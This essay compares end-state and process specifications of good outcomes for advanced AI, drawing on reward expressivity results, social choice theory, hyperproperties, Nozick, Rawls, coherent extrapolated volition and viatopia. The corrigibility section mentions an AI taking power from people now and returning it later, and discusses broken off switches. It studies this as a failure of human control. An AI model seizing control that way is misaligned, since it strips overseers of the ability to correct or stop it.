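# Specifying good outcomes for advanced AI by end state or by process, and whether process requirements can conflict

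## Outcomes, histories and objectives

A target for advanced AI describes what such systems should bring about or help bring about. Some targets describe a final condition of the world, such as one without poverty or preventable disease. Others describe how the world should develop, for example with the consent of the people who live in it or without irreversible steps. People who agree on the final condition can still disagree about the process for reaching it, and a target that covers the process usually includes several requirements, which may conflict. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from economics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn to act from numerical scores.

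Suppose the residents of one city debate a draft of their first constitution for a year and then adopt it in a free vote, while the governor of another city imposes the identical text as its first constitution by decree. Three years later, both cities have the same courts, rights and incomes. Are the outcomes equally good?

Whether the two outcomes are equal depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is only the condition of the cities at the end of the third year, the two are equal by stipulation. If it also includes how the cities got there, one outcome contains a free vote and the other a decree, and someone may reasonably care about that difference. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) pointed out that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choice, including who does the choosing. The literature on his work calls an outcome in the narrow sense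 a "culmination outcome" and one in the wide sense a "comprehensive outcome". So a person who judges everything by outcomes can still object to the decree.

Memories, resentment and precedents left by the decree would exist at the end of year three, just as the courts do, so they would count as differences in the cities' final condition. Some might argue that such differences mean the cities could never end up the same. The example assumes that the decree leaves no trace anyone cares about. How much of the past can be included in a description of the present is a separate question.

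### Scoring the two cities

A state is the condition of the world at one moment. In the example of a city's constitution, there are three states: no constitution, a draft under debate, and a constitution in force. An action is something the decision-maker does in a state. A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation that might come up, including those that never do. For example, the policy "call a vote, and if the draft fails, call another" includes an action for a failed vote even if the first draft passes. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* adds the reward, a single number that the decision-maker receives after each step. The decision-maker's goal is to maximize the total reward over the long run.

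Later benefits often get less weight than immediate ones. The discount factor, γ (gamma), multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, a benefit one year away counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, and a benefit two years away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Three yearly rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, starting today, therefore have a discounted total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

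The constitution is in force for all three years in the city with the decree, but for two in the city with the vote, because the residents there spend the first year on debate. Here are four ways to score the two cities.

| Scoring rule | Free vote | Decree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for having the constitution at the end, nothing else | 10 | 10 |
| 10 points for each year in force, γ = 0.9 | 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 | 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 |
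| The same, but 18 points a year if the residents voted for it, γ = 0.9 | 0 + 16.2 + 14.58 = 30.78 | 27.1 |
| 18 or 10 points a year as above, γ = 0.5 | 0 + 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 | 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 |

The 10 points for the final constitution are an end-state specification. They depend only on the condition in which a future ends, so the cities tie. Awarding 10 points a year takes account of what happens along the way, but it favours the decree because the decree is quicker. Adding up scores over time therefore gives consent no weight unless the scoring explicitly assigns it a value, and even then the impatient scorer with γ = 0.5 prefers the decree.

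Suppose the first draft has a one in four chance of defeat, and a second draft, a year later, is certain to pass. At γ = 0.9, the policy of calling votes scores 30.78 points if the first draft passes and 14.58 if it is defeated. Its expected score is ¾ × 30.78 + ¼ × 14.58 = 26.73, slightly below the decree's 27.1. On these numbers, someone can prefer the history in which the first draft passes and still choose the policy of decreeing.

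The bonus for a voted constitution also requires a record of year one. In year three both cities are in the same state (constitution in force) and both governors take the same action (govern). A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot give 18 points in one city and 10 in the other. Sometimes a penalty can replace the record. If the governor loses 12 points at the moment of the decree and both cities earn 10 points a year, the decree scores 15.1, below the vote's 17.1. This works because the objection is to a single visible action, but it does not work for every task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward.

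Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The warning applies to steps that matter only as a means. Rewarding a free vote would be the same mistake if the vote were merely a reliable way to get a good constitution, but not if people want the vote for its own sake, because it is then part of what they want achieved.

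A score of 18 has no meaning in isolation, as Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. It has meaning through the preferences it expresses, and doubling every figure in the table would leave those preferences unchanged. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start with the preferences instead. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, or of gambles over histories where chance plays a part, and ask when rewards can reproduce it. If the ranking meets four standard axioms of rational choice, it can always be reproduced by giving each step a reward equal to the value it adds to the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened. To guarantee a Markovian reward, they need a fifth axiom, about how adding a step at the start of two histories affects the preference between them.

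### Rankings, unanimity and impossibility

Two of those four axioms, completeness and transitivity, matter far beyond reinforcement learning. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, it places one above the other or declares them equal. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Completeness is more demanding than it may seem, because declaring two options equal is itself a judgment about them. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who has no preference between them, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. A person who cannot say whether a freer but poorer future is better than a richer but more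 regimented one is probably not declaring them equal, since a slight improvement to either future would break a tie but might leave that person still unable to choose.

The least controversial requirement for combining several people's rankings into a collective one is usually the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must rank the first above the second. Pareto indifference requires the collective ranking to treat two options as equal if everyone is indifferent between them. The Pareto condition is weak. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recounts how economists came to rely on it after they lost faith in comparing one person's gains with another's, and notes that it has no bearing on questions of distribution, where interests conflict.

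How the Pareto condition ranks the two cities depends on what the residents rank. If they rank constitutions, they are all indifferent, because both cities have the same text, and Pareto indifference ranks the vote and the decree equally. If they rank histories and all prefer to have voted, the Pareto condition ranks the vote above the decree. Unanimity doesn't help decide whether they should rank constitutions or histories.

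Problems arise quickly once residents disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with an example that fits the first city well. Three residents consider drafts A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so the majority's ranking is not transitive even though each resident's is.

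This is already a small impossibility theorem, meaning a proof that no rule or ranking meets every condition on a stated list. Here, no rule can settle each pair of options by majority, accept whatever rankings people bring, and always produce a complete and transitive collective ranking. The proof does not show which of these three conditions to give up. One could adopt a different voting rule, accept the cycle and break it by lot, or require the rule to work only where disagreements are milder. If the last resident had ranked the drafts A, C, B instead, majority voting would have produced the orderly ranking A, B, C. An impossibility theorem of this sort applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and a given group of people may never hold rankings that cause the problem.

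Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, the most famous result of this type, has a longer list of conditions, which Arrow regarded as value judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible, while Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective choices. Both accept the mathematics but disagree about which condition to give up.

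Sen's Nobel lecture also explains why strong positive results are close to impossibility results. Several rules may satisfy a short list of conditions, so a theorist who wants to single one out keeps adding conditions until only one rule is left. One more condition may then leave none. Finding an impossibility close to a positive result therefore does not show that the subject is confused.

### Choosing a target and getting a system to follow it

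People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals, commonly split it into two problems: getting a system to reliably adopt any chosen goal, and deciding which goal to choose. The essay *How to specify an alignment target* criticizes this split, with some justification, because some targets are easier to implement than others. For instance, the AI company Anthropic once trained an assistant to be "helpful and harmless" without writing a detailed specification of either word. Crowd workers compared the model's answers, and their ratings largely determined what the words meant in practice, so the training method supplied part of the target.

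Choosing a goal for an AI system and getting the system to follow it are still worth treating as separate problems. Even if the AI system in the governor's office were perfectly obedient, it would remain undecided whether it should draft a decree or organise a vote. An excellent answer to that question is of little use if the system ignores it. The choice between an end state and a process is part of choosing the goal.

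"Process supervision" is a different subject from specifying outcomes by process, despite the similar name. The research organisation Ought uses the phrase for a way of building and training AI systems in which people check whether each step of the work is sound, instead of scoring only the final result. In a literature review, for example, they would check how the system searched for studies and why it discarded some of them. Such a system could serve an end-state target, just as a system trained purely on results could serve a process target.

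### Two senses of "static"

The word "static" causes a similar confusion. An end-state target is static because it describes the world at one moment, but researchers also call preferences static when they assume that those preferences do not change while the AI acts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques unrealistically assume fixed preferences. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several ways preferences can change, including drift, learning and reflection.

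A target can be static in one sense without being static in the other. The residents in the earlier example thought a voted constitution worth 18 points a year and a decreed one worth 10. Suppose that after some time under the decree they stop caring about votes and would give 10 points to either. The vote then scores higher by their original preferences, 30.78 to 27.1, but the decree scores higher by their later ones, 27.1 to 17.1. Both comparisons cover the whole history, so a target that includes the process must still specify whether the earlier or later preferences count. Carroll and colleagues let an objective depend on the entire trajectory in their formal treatment, and they still have to choose which version of a person should evaluate it. The same choice arises for an end-state target that refers to what people want. "A world that its inhabitants are happy with" could mean happy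 by the standards they have now or by the standards they will have when they get there.

*How to specify an alignment target* uses "static" in yet another sense, for a target that humans write once and never revise. This sense concerns who may change the target later, not what the target contains. For example, a permanent requirement to hold free elections every four years would be static in this sense, even though it is a requirement about process.

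## End-state requirements and process requirements

A process requirement is one property that a process specification demands. Requirements differ in how much one has to know about a future to check them. "No one is poor" is a state requirement, because one can check it by looking at what people own and earn on a single day. "No one was coerced" is a history requirement, because checking it requires knowing the past. Two people may have the same job at the same salary, even though one accepted an offer and the other gave in to a threat. "People could still have chosen otherwise" is a branching requirement. It concerns events that never took place, so checking it requires knowing which other histories were possible, and possible histories branch wherever someone has a choice.

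The wording of a requirement can be misleading about its kind. "No one is ever poor" uses the same test of poverty as "no one is poor" but applies it to every moment, so it is a history requirement, and a future that reaches abundance after a famine fails it. "Everyone is free to leave" is a branching requirement despite its present tense, because a snapshot of people at home does not show whether border guards would let them through. "No irreversible steps" is also a branching requirement, although it sounds like a ban on certain events, because whether a step is irreversible depends on whether anyone could undo it, even if no one ever tries. Consent is harder to classify. Whether someone said yes is a fact about the history, but most people would also want to know whether she could have said no. If they are right, valid consent is partly a branching requirement.

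### Possibilities that never happen

Suppose two cities vote on a draft constitution using voting machines. In one city the machines work. In the other, a fault that nobody ever discovers makes them report a majority for the draft however people vote. The residents of both cities vote in favour, and both cities adopt the constitution. Only the residents with working machines could have rejected the draft, but the votes, the announcement and the result are the same in both cities, so any pass/fail test based only on the history of events must give both the same verdict.

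Computer scientists ran into this difficulty when they tried to specify security policies. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system by the set of all histories, or traces, it could produce. A trace property is a set of acceptable histories, and a system has the property if every history it could produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, and therefore a set of sets of histories. In their example, "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property, because each execution passes or fails independently. If the limit applies to the mean over all executions, it is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution may be acceptable as long as slow ones are rare.

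Here are the histories that are possible in the two cities, and in a third where "yes" is the only option on the ballot.

| City | Possible histories |
|---|---|
| Working machines | Majority for the draft, constitution in force; majority against, draft dropped |
| Faulty machines | Majority for the draft, constitution in force; majority against, constitution in force |
| "Yes" is the only option | Majority for the draft, constitution in force |

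A rule imposed on every possible history, such as "if the majority votes against the draft, the governor drops it", can be too weak to replace a hyperproperty. The faulty machines do break this rule in the history where people vote against the draft. But a governor can comply with it by removing "no" from the ballot, because then nobody can vote against the draft.

No trace property can hold for the city with working machines but fail for the city with the "yes"-only ballot. Every history that is possible with the "yes"-only ballot is also possible with working machines, so if every history with working machines passes a test, every history with the "yes"-only ballot passes it too. The requirement that people could have rejected the draft is not a trace property, because it requires a certain history to be possible, and a trace property can only rule histories out.

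The same reasoning applies to carrying out a plan. Programmers often start with a loose specification and narrow down what the program may do, which is called refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. In their example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A programmer could refine it into a system that always outputs the secret bit. The original system allowed each of those outputs, but the refined one reveals the secret. So even if a loosely described plan leaves people a choice, some ways of carrying it out may not.

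Ballot secrecy is another hyperproperty, because whether officials can work out one resident's vote depends on what they would have seen if she had voted differently. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for such requirements. Many of these requirements take the form "for every possible history there is another such that...". A computer can always check whether a given finite system meets a requirement written in HyperLTL, the standard language, although the computation needed rises steeply with each alternation between "every" and "some". But no procedure can decide, for every requirement of this form, whether some system could meet it.

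Even a set of possible histories can omit when a choice was open. Suppose the residents of two cities debate for a year and end up with draft A or draft B. In one city they choose after the debate, while in the other a secret lottery decides the outcome on the first day. If the histories include only the debate and the draft, both cities have the same two possible histories. Clarkson and Schneider deal with this by including information about transitions in the states.

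### Historical principles and fair procedures

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which also proposes a society specified by process, Robert Nozick draws a related distinction between historical and end-result principles of distributive justice. On a historical principle, whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. On an end-result principle, it depends only on the structure of the distribution, so if it is just for one person to have ten and another five, it is equally just for them to swap shares. Nozick thinks most people find end-result principles incomplete, because they want to know what a prisoner did before judging whether her share is fair.

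Nozick also counts a principle as end-result if it depends on a series of distributions, for example by giving someone more now because she had less earlier. In the terms used here, that would be a history requirement, since applying it requires knowing the past. His historical principles are narrower because they depend on how people acquired and transferred their holdings, which a list of everyone's holdings in each year would not show.

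Nozick's best-known example starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks just. A million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. Anyone who wants to preserve the original pattern has to forbid such payments or keep reversing them. An egalitarian can reply that people never had an unlimited right to pass on their shares. Even so, the example shows that a requirement on the distribution at every moment can conflict with a requirement to let people exchange things freely.

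John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice, which give different reasons for wanting a procedure. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if several people want to divide a cake equally, they can let one of them cut it and take the last piece. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but no trial procedure always does. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. When people freely make a series of fair bets, nobody can say in advance who ought to end up with the money, and any distribution that results is fair because the bets were fair.

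For the cake and the trial, the procedure is a means to a good result. Someone with a machine that cut equal slices would lose nothing by skipping the rule about the last piece. With fair betting, however, Rawls insists that people must actually carry out the procedure, since almost any distribution could have come about through fair bets.

If an AI system could predict a city's vote on a constitution with perfect accuracy, someone who values the vote as a way of finding a good constitution could accept the prediction instead, or skip even the prediction if the system could identify a good constitution directly. Someone who thinks the vote makes the constitution legitimate could accept neither substitute. Both would demand a vote today, and their disagreement would appear only once such a system existed. Pure procedural justice also involves a branching requirement, which means that other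 outcomes must have been possible. A roulette wheel rigged to stop at 17 can produce the same history as a fair wheel that happens to stop there, but only the fair wheel could have stopped elsewhere.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, makes a similar distinction about an AI system's preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between courses of action by comparing the states of the world after each is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". An AI system could achieve the second by taking power from people now and giving it back much later. He argues that no ranking of states long after the plan is complete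 can express the first preference.

Byrnes's proposal keeps preferences over future states. In his sketch, an AI system scores each plan on how many paperclips the universe will ultimately contain and on how well the plan fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two scores. He accepts that a system that scored plans only on paperclips would make more of them. He also expects powerful future systems to have preferences about the distant future, and criticises people who think they can avoid this.

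One commenter pointed out that earlier formal work on corrigibility (letting people shut an AI system down or change its goals) had not been limited to future states. The utility function in one of those papers depended on an action, an observation and a second action, which made up the complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes conceded that he had not read another of the papers, which defined reward on histories. A second commenter thought his proposal was too abstract and wanted a mathematical definition of "the human remains in control" in a simple toy environment.

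Such a definition would need more than a history, because if nobody ever presses the off switch, the history may be the same whether or not the switch works. People with a broken switch are not in control, even if the system does everything they want. "Remain in control" is therefore a branching requirement that has to hold throughout a period, which may be part of why it is hard to formalise.

### Recording the history in the state

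A preference about what happens along the way can make odd behaviour reasonable. Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the case in 2017 to show how someone with inconsistent preferences wastes money. But if the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, she is buying cheap entertainment. Rohin Shah generalised the point in 2018, showing that any behaviour is optimal under some preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of events. So we can't predict what someone will do just from knowing that they have some preference over histories. A specific requirement, such as "no one was coerced", still rules out a great deal.

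A stronger objection is that the distinction between state and history is empty because a state can include a record of the past. Let s₀ be the first state, a₀ the first action and so on, and treat the whole sequence so far as the new state:

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ..., s).

Each step adds an action and the state that follows to the history. The final state contains the complete history, so any score for the history is also a score for the final state. In the earlier example of the two constitutions, one can split "constitution in force" into "in force after a vote" and "in force after a decree". A Markovian reward can then give 18 points a year for one and 10 for the other.

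Including a record of past events in the end state formally turns every history requirement into a state requirement. But if the record is a physical object, such as the city archive, a governor who is scored on it can raise the score by altering it. For example, a forged deed can make the land registry look just as it would after an honest sale that never happened. If the record is instead defined to be accurate, whoever does the scoring is still judging histories, even if they are called states.

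The number of possible records also grows quickly. With two states and two actions, there are four combinations at each step, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible records after ten steps and over a trillion after twenty. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives this growth as a reason to doubt that a system could learn from rewards that depend on arbitrary histories. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable even to compute such rewards.

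A short record of the past is often enough. One bit can record whether a decision was made by vote or by decree, and Silviu Pitis found a compact record for combining the preferences of people who discount the future differently. A "reward machine" attaches a small automaton to the reward function to keep track of what matters. But to shorten the record, the designer has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter.

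Even a complete record of what happened omits possibilities that nobody took. The city with working voting machines and the city with faulty ones have the same full history, so adding history to the state does not distinguish them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study goals that depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does, which they call modal tasks. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must remain able to go back, even if it never does.

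They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal task does. A designer can construct it by working out which states allow a return and penalising the others. But unless the modal task is trivial, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment. Suppose a robot enters a back room, and should lose a point only if the door locks behind it. A reward that depends only on the state "in the back room" and the action "walk in" gives the same score whether or not the door locks. So the designer must know how the doors work before writing the reward, which defeats much of the purpose of a system that learns about unfamiliar surroundings.

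One could also include the rules of the environment in the state, such as how each door works and what each voting machine would do with a different vote. The rewriting would then cover branching requirements too. But this "state" would contain the past, the present and everything that could have happened, so every specification would count as an end-state specification. The boundary between end-state and process requirements therefore depends on how one defines a state. Under any definition, checking "no one was coerced" takes more information than checking "no one is poor".

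### The same action in two states

With an ordinary definition of state, some simple requirements cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. Suppose an official sets the closing time of the polls, first for the north of a city and then for the south. She may choose early or late, but she must choose the same time for both. There are two states (deciding for the north and deciding for the south) and two actions, which give four policies. Only early in both and late in both are acceptable.

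Let N and S be the rewards for the decisions in the north and south, with a subscript for early or late, and let γ be the discount factor. The two uniform policies have these totals:

- early in both: N(early) + γS(early)
- late in both: N(late) + γS(late)

The mixed policies contain the same four terms in different pairs:

- early in the north, late in the south: N(early) + γS(late)
- late in the north, early in the south: N(late) + γS(early)

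The two uniform policies have the same combined score as the two mixed ones. If both uniform policies score 19, the mixed policies add up to 38, so either both score 19 or one of them scores more. For example, suppose the rewards are 19 for early and 10 for late in the north, and 0 for early and 10 for late in the south, with the south's reward discounted by γ = 0.9. Each uniform policy then scores 19, but early in the north and late in the south scores 19 + 9 = 28. Any reward that makes both uniform policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

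*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves the same result for the opposite case, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one of the two states. The result holds even if the discount factor or the effects of actions on the state are changed. The paper also mentions the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction is allowed. DeepMind (2021) illustrates the result with a robot that may go all the way round a grid either clockwise or counterclockwise.

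The difficulty comes from accepting two ways of being consistent. If early closing in both districts were the only acceptable policy, a reward for early closing would be enough. A one-bit record of the northern decision solves the problem, since the official can then earn 10 points in the south whenever her decision there matches it.

These failures also occur outside contrived examples. In simulations, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. Nearly all settings had some sets that no Markovian reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also provide an efficient algorithm that, given exact knowledge of the environment, finds a suitable Markovian reward or establishes that none exists.

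### Later work on the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. The official's task is a counterexample if the reward must be Markovian and the description of her situation must stay the same. Bowling and colleagues identified the assumption that fails, an additional axiom which implies that someone indifferent between two continuations must remain indifferent when the same first step is added to both. A person who wants equal treatment may not mind whether the polls in the south close early or late when she considers the south alone, but she does mind once the polls in the north have closed early. Her preference is intelligible, and someone who cares about consistent treatment has good reason to reject the axiom.

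Skalse and Abate extended the negative results to goals that combine several rewards. A single Markovian reward can express such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out maximizing the lowest reward. It also rules out maximizing one reward provided that another reaches a threshold, except in special cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold or none exceeds it. Process requirements fit naturally into this second form. For example, a city might want the highest possible income provided that public consent stays above a certain level, and no fixed weighting of income and consent would rank all policies as that goal does.

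These results require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Under a weaker standard, the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and a Markovian reward can do this whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because learning systems in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so how the reward ranks the other policies affects what they do. The limit applies to what a single Markovian reward can express, and researchers have built specialized learning algorithms for several goals that exceed it, including maximizing one score subject to a threshold on another.

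## Proposals that specify a process

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* proposes a world of many communities, each with its own idea of a good society. People may leave any community, and nobody may impose their idea on anyone else. One community could ban private property while another abolished taxes, and the framework would allow both. It would rule out the same two communities if either posted guards to keep its members in, even if nobody ever tried to leave.

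In a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill mentions two similar ideas, Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" and his own "morally exploratory world". In the latter, people's free choices among societies are supposed to make the best ones prevail over time. That hope goes beyond the right to leave, because a world where people moved freely for centuries and no way of life ever prevailed would still satisfy both of Nozick's rules.

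People who are free to move may also find that the other communities are all alike. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, sorts worlds made up of many communities by two variables, how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. If cultures are strong, open borders give the world Nozick hoped for, while closed borders trap people in their communities. If cultures are weak, one culture may absorb all the others when borders are open, and every community stagnates when they are closed. The typology shows that a right to leave protects variety only if something else keeps the communities distinct, though it doesn't show which of these worlds is likely.

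Ramsahoye also considers a world of closed communities in which everyone happens to live in the one they want. Ramsahoye rates this world as moderately good but still counts the inability to leave as a defect. A harder case for Nozick's rules is a state that can design its members' minds so that they never wish to leave, since it could keep its borders open without losing anyone.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

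Nozick's framework relies on the choices people actually make. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an advanced AI system to act on the choices people would make if they were wiser and better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so the paper calls box B Fred's "volition", even though his decision is box A.

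Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. The AI system would predict what people would want if:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better;
- they were more the people they wished they were, so that if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to outgrow his hatred, the wish to kill does not count;
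- they had "grown up farther together", influencing each other as people do, instead of reasoning alone.

The system would then act where these predicted wants agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the system should leave the options open and wait. People's wishes about the extrapolation itself also count, so the system might rewrite or replace itself.

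Yudkowsky names three things that make a predicted want less reliable: spread (the prediction is uncertain), muddle (the person's wants contradict each other) and distance (the want would be hard to explain to the person today). All three should weaken instructions to do something faster than instructions not to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. In Yudkowsky's view, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

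Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for finding out what arrangement people want with an arrangement they might like to live under. CEV was supposed to be only the starting procedure, and it could hand over to a legislature, a constitution or something that is not an AI system. He therefore moved the rules about agreement and influence out of the starting procedure and into the possible arrangements, though he thought some of them might still appear in the procedure. If people must compromise on every change, they must also compromise on whether to drop that requirement, so a poor rule could last forever.

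For the same reason, he rejected a starting procedure that gives each person their own wish. A collective procedure can later hand decisions over to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them. He wanted the starting procedure to avoid any step that people could not undo.

Yudkowsky gives seven aims for the starting procedure:

1. Defend humans, the future of humankind and "humane nature", meaning what people wish they were.
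2. Allow for moral growth, since later generations may find some ordinary practice of today as appalling as slavery.
3. Do not leave humankind wishing for the rest of eternity that the programmers had done something differently.
4. Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind. The programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.
5. Avoid giving people today a motive to fight over the starting procedure.
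6. Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny.
7. Help people.

Yudkowsky gives CEV no bill of rights because he wants to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He accepts that 80% of humanity, once extrapolated, might vote to exclude the other 20%, but if the programmers wrote in protections, they would be deciding for everyone. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He does consider a safeguard called a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. The programmers may stop the system but not steer it. Since repeated refusals would amount to steering, he would allow them about three attempts, and a choice among three gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

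In CEV, people grow up together only in the system's predictions. Like the predicted vote on a constitution, this would not satisfy anyone who thinks people must actually take part. But Yudkowsky also wanted a real process to come after the predicted one. He described life under CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, and he expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their volitions. He also thought the system should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, so that they would work out their own philosophies.

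Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the proposal more cautiously. The system would work out what each person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, understood themselves better and had some more self-control. It should act on wishes that nearly everyone would share, such as not being turned into paperclips, but not on matters where people would disagree, such as pizza toppings. Arbital advises against using CEV for a project's first AI system, which it says should perform a limited task that removes the immediate danger.

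The restatement also shows how much depends on the rule for combining wants. To explain how a small minority with strong views could protect animals, Arbital refers to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over decisions. In the original version, if bargaining fails, one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note conceding an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would choose heaven for all, the prospect they face without a deal is

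0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore give the 1% control of all the resources in the future in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a starting point. The objection leaves open whether some other bargaining rule would work. But two systems could both extrapolate everyone perfectly and still produce very different futures, because they combine the results differently.

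### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that people do the reflecting themselves. In their "long reflection", the world first becomes stable and safe from calamity. People then debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be.

This proposal requires safety, stability and actual reflection. It combines a process with an end state, since the debate is supposed to identify a society worth building. The definition does not specify who takes part, how a conclusion becomes a decision, or what happens if some people want to act before the debate is over. If one group decided to settle distant galaxies under its own laws while everyone else was still debating what those laws should be, stability would seem to require that someone could stop the group, but the definition does not include such a power.

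MacAskill now thinks the long reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, could do so much thinking. Whether people would still be reflecting for themselves presumably depends on how much of the thinking they do.

### Viatopia

MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research institute Forethought, he defines viatopia as a temporary condition of society that puts it "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody can yet describe that future. The name means "by way of this place", and MacAskill thinks people can often recognise a good waystation without knowing the destination. A teenager with no career plans can see that a good education keeps options open, and adventurers lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground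 to see the terrain. MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to both aiming at an ideal society and solving urgent problems one at a time.

He starts from Rawls's "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought extends the idea to societies. Whatever future its members aim for, a society would benefit from:

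- plenty of material goods;
- advanced science and technology;
- enough coordination to prevent war and other contests in which the losses outweigh the gains;
- the means to benefit from trade;
- a very small risk of catastrophe.

A society that has all of these could still head in a bad direction, so MacAskill adds five conditions that would help it steer:

- a wide variety of futures remains possible;
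- people have the ability and motivation to reflect on their values;
- collective deliberation lets better arguments win out over time;
- decision-making processes help people realise what they value as fully as possible;
- these structures are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill calls the lists provisional. They mix state requirements, such as wealth, with branching requirements, such as open options and stability. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* quotes MacAskill's further requirement that many different moral points of view can flourish. It treats viatopia as a more general idea that incorporates Nozick's.

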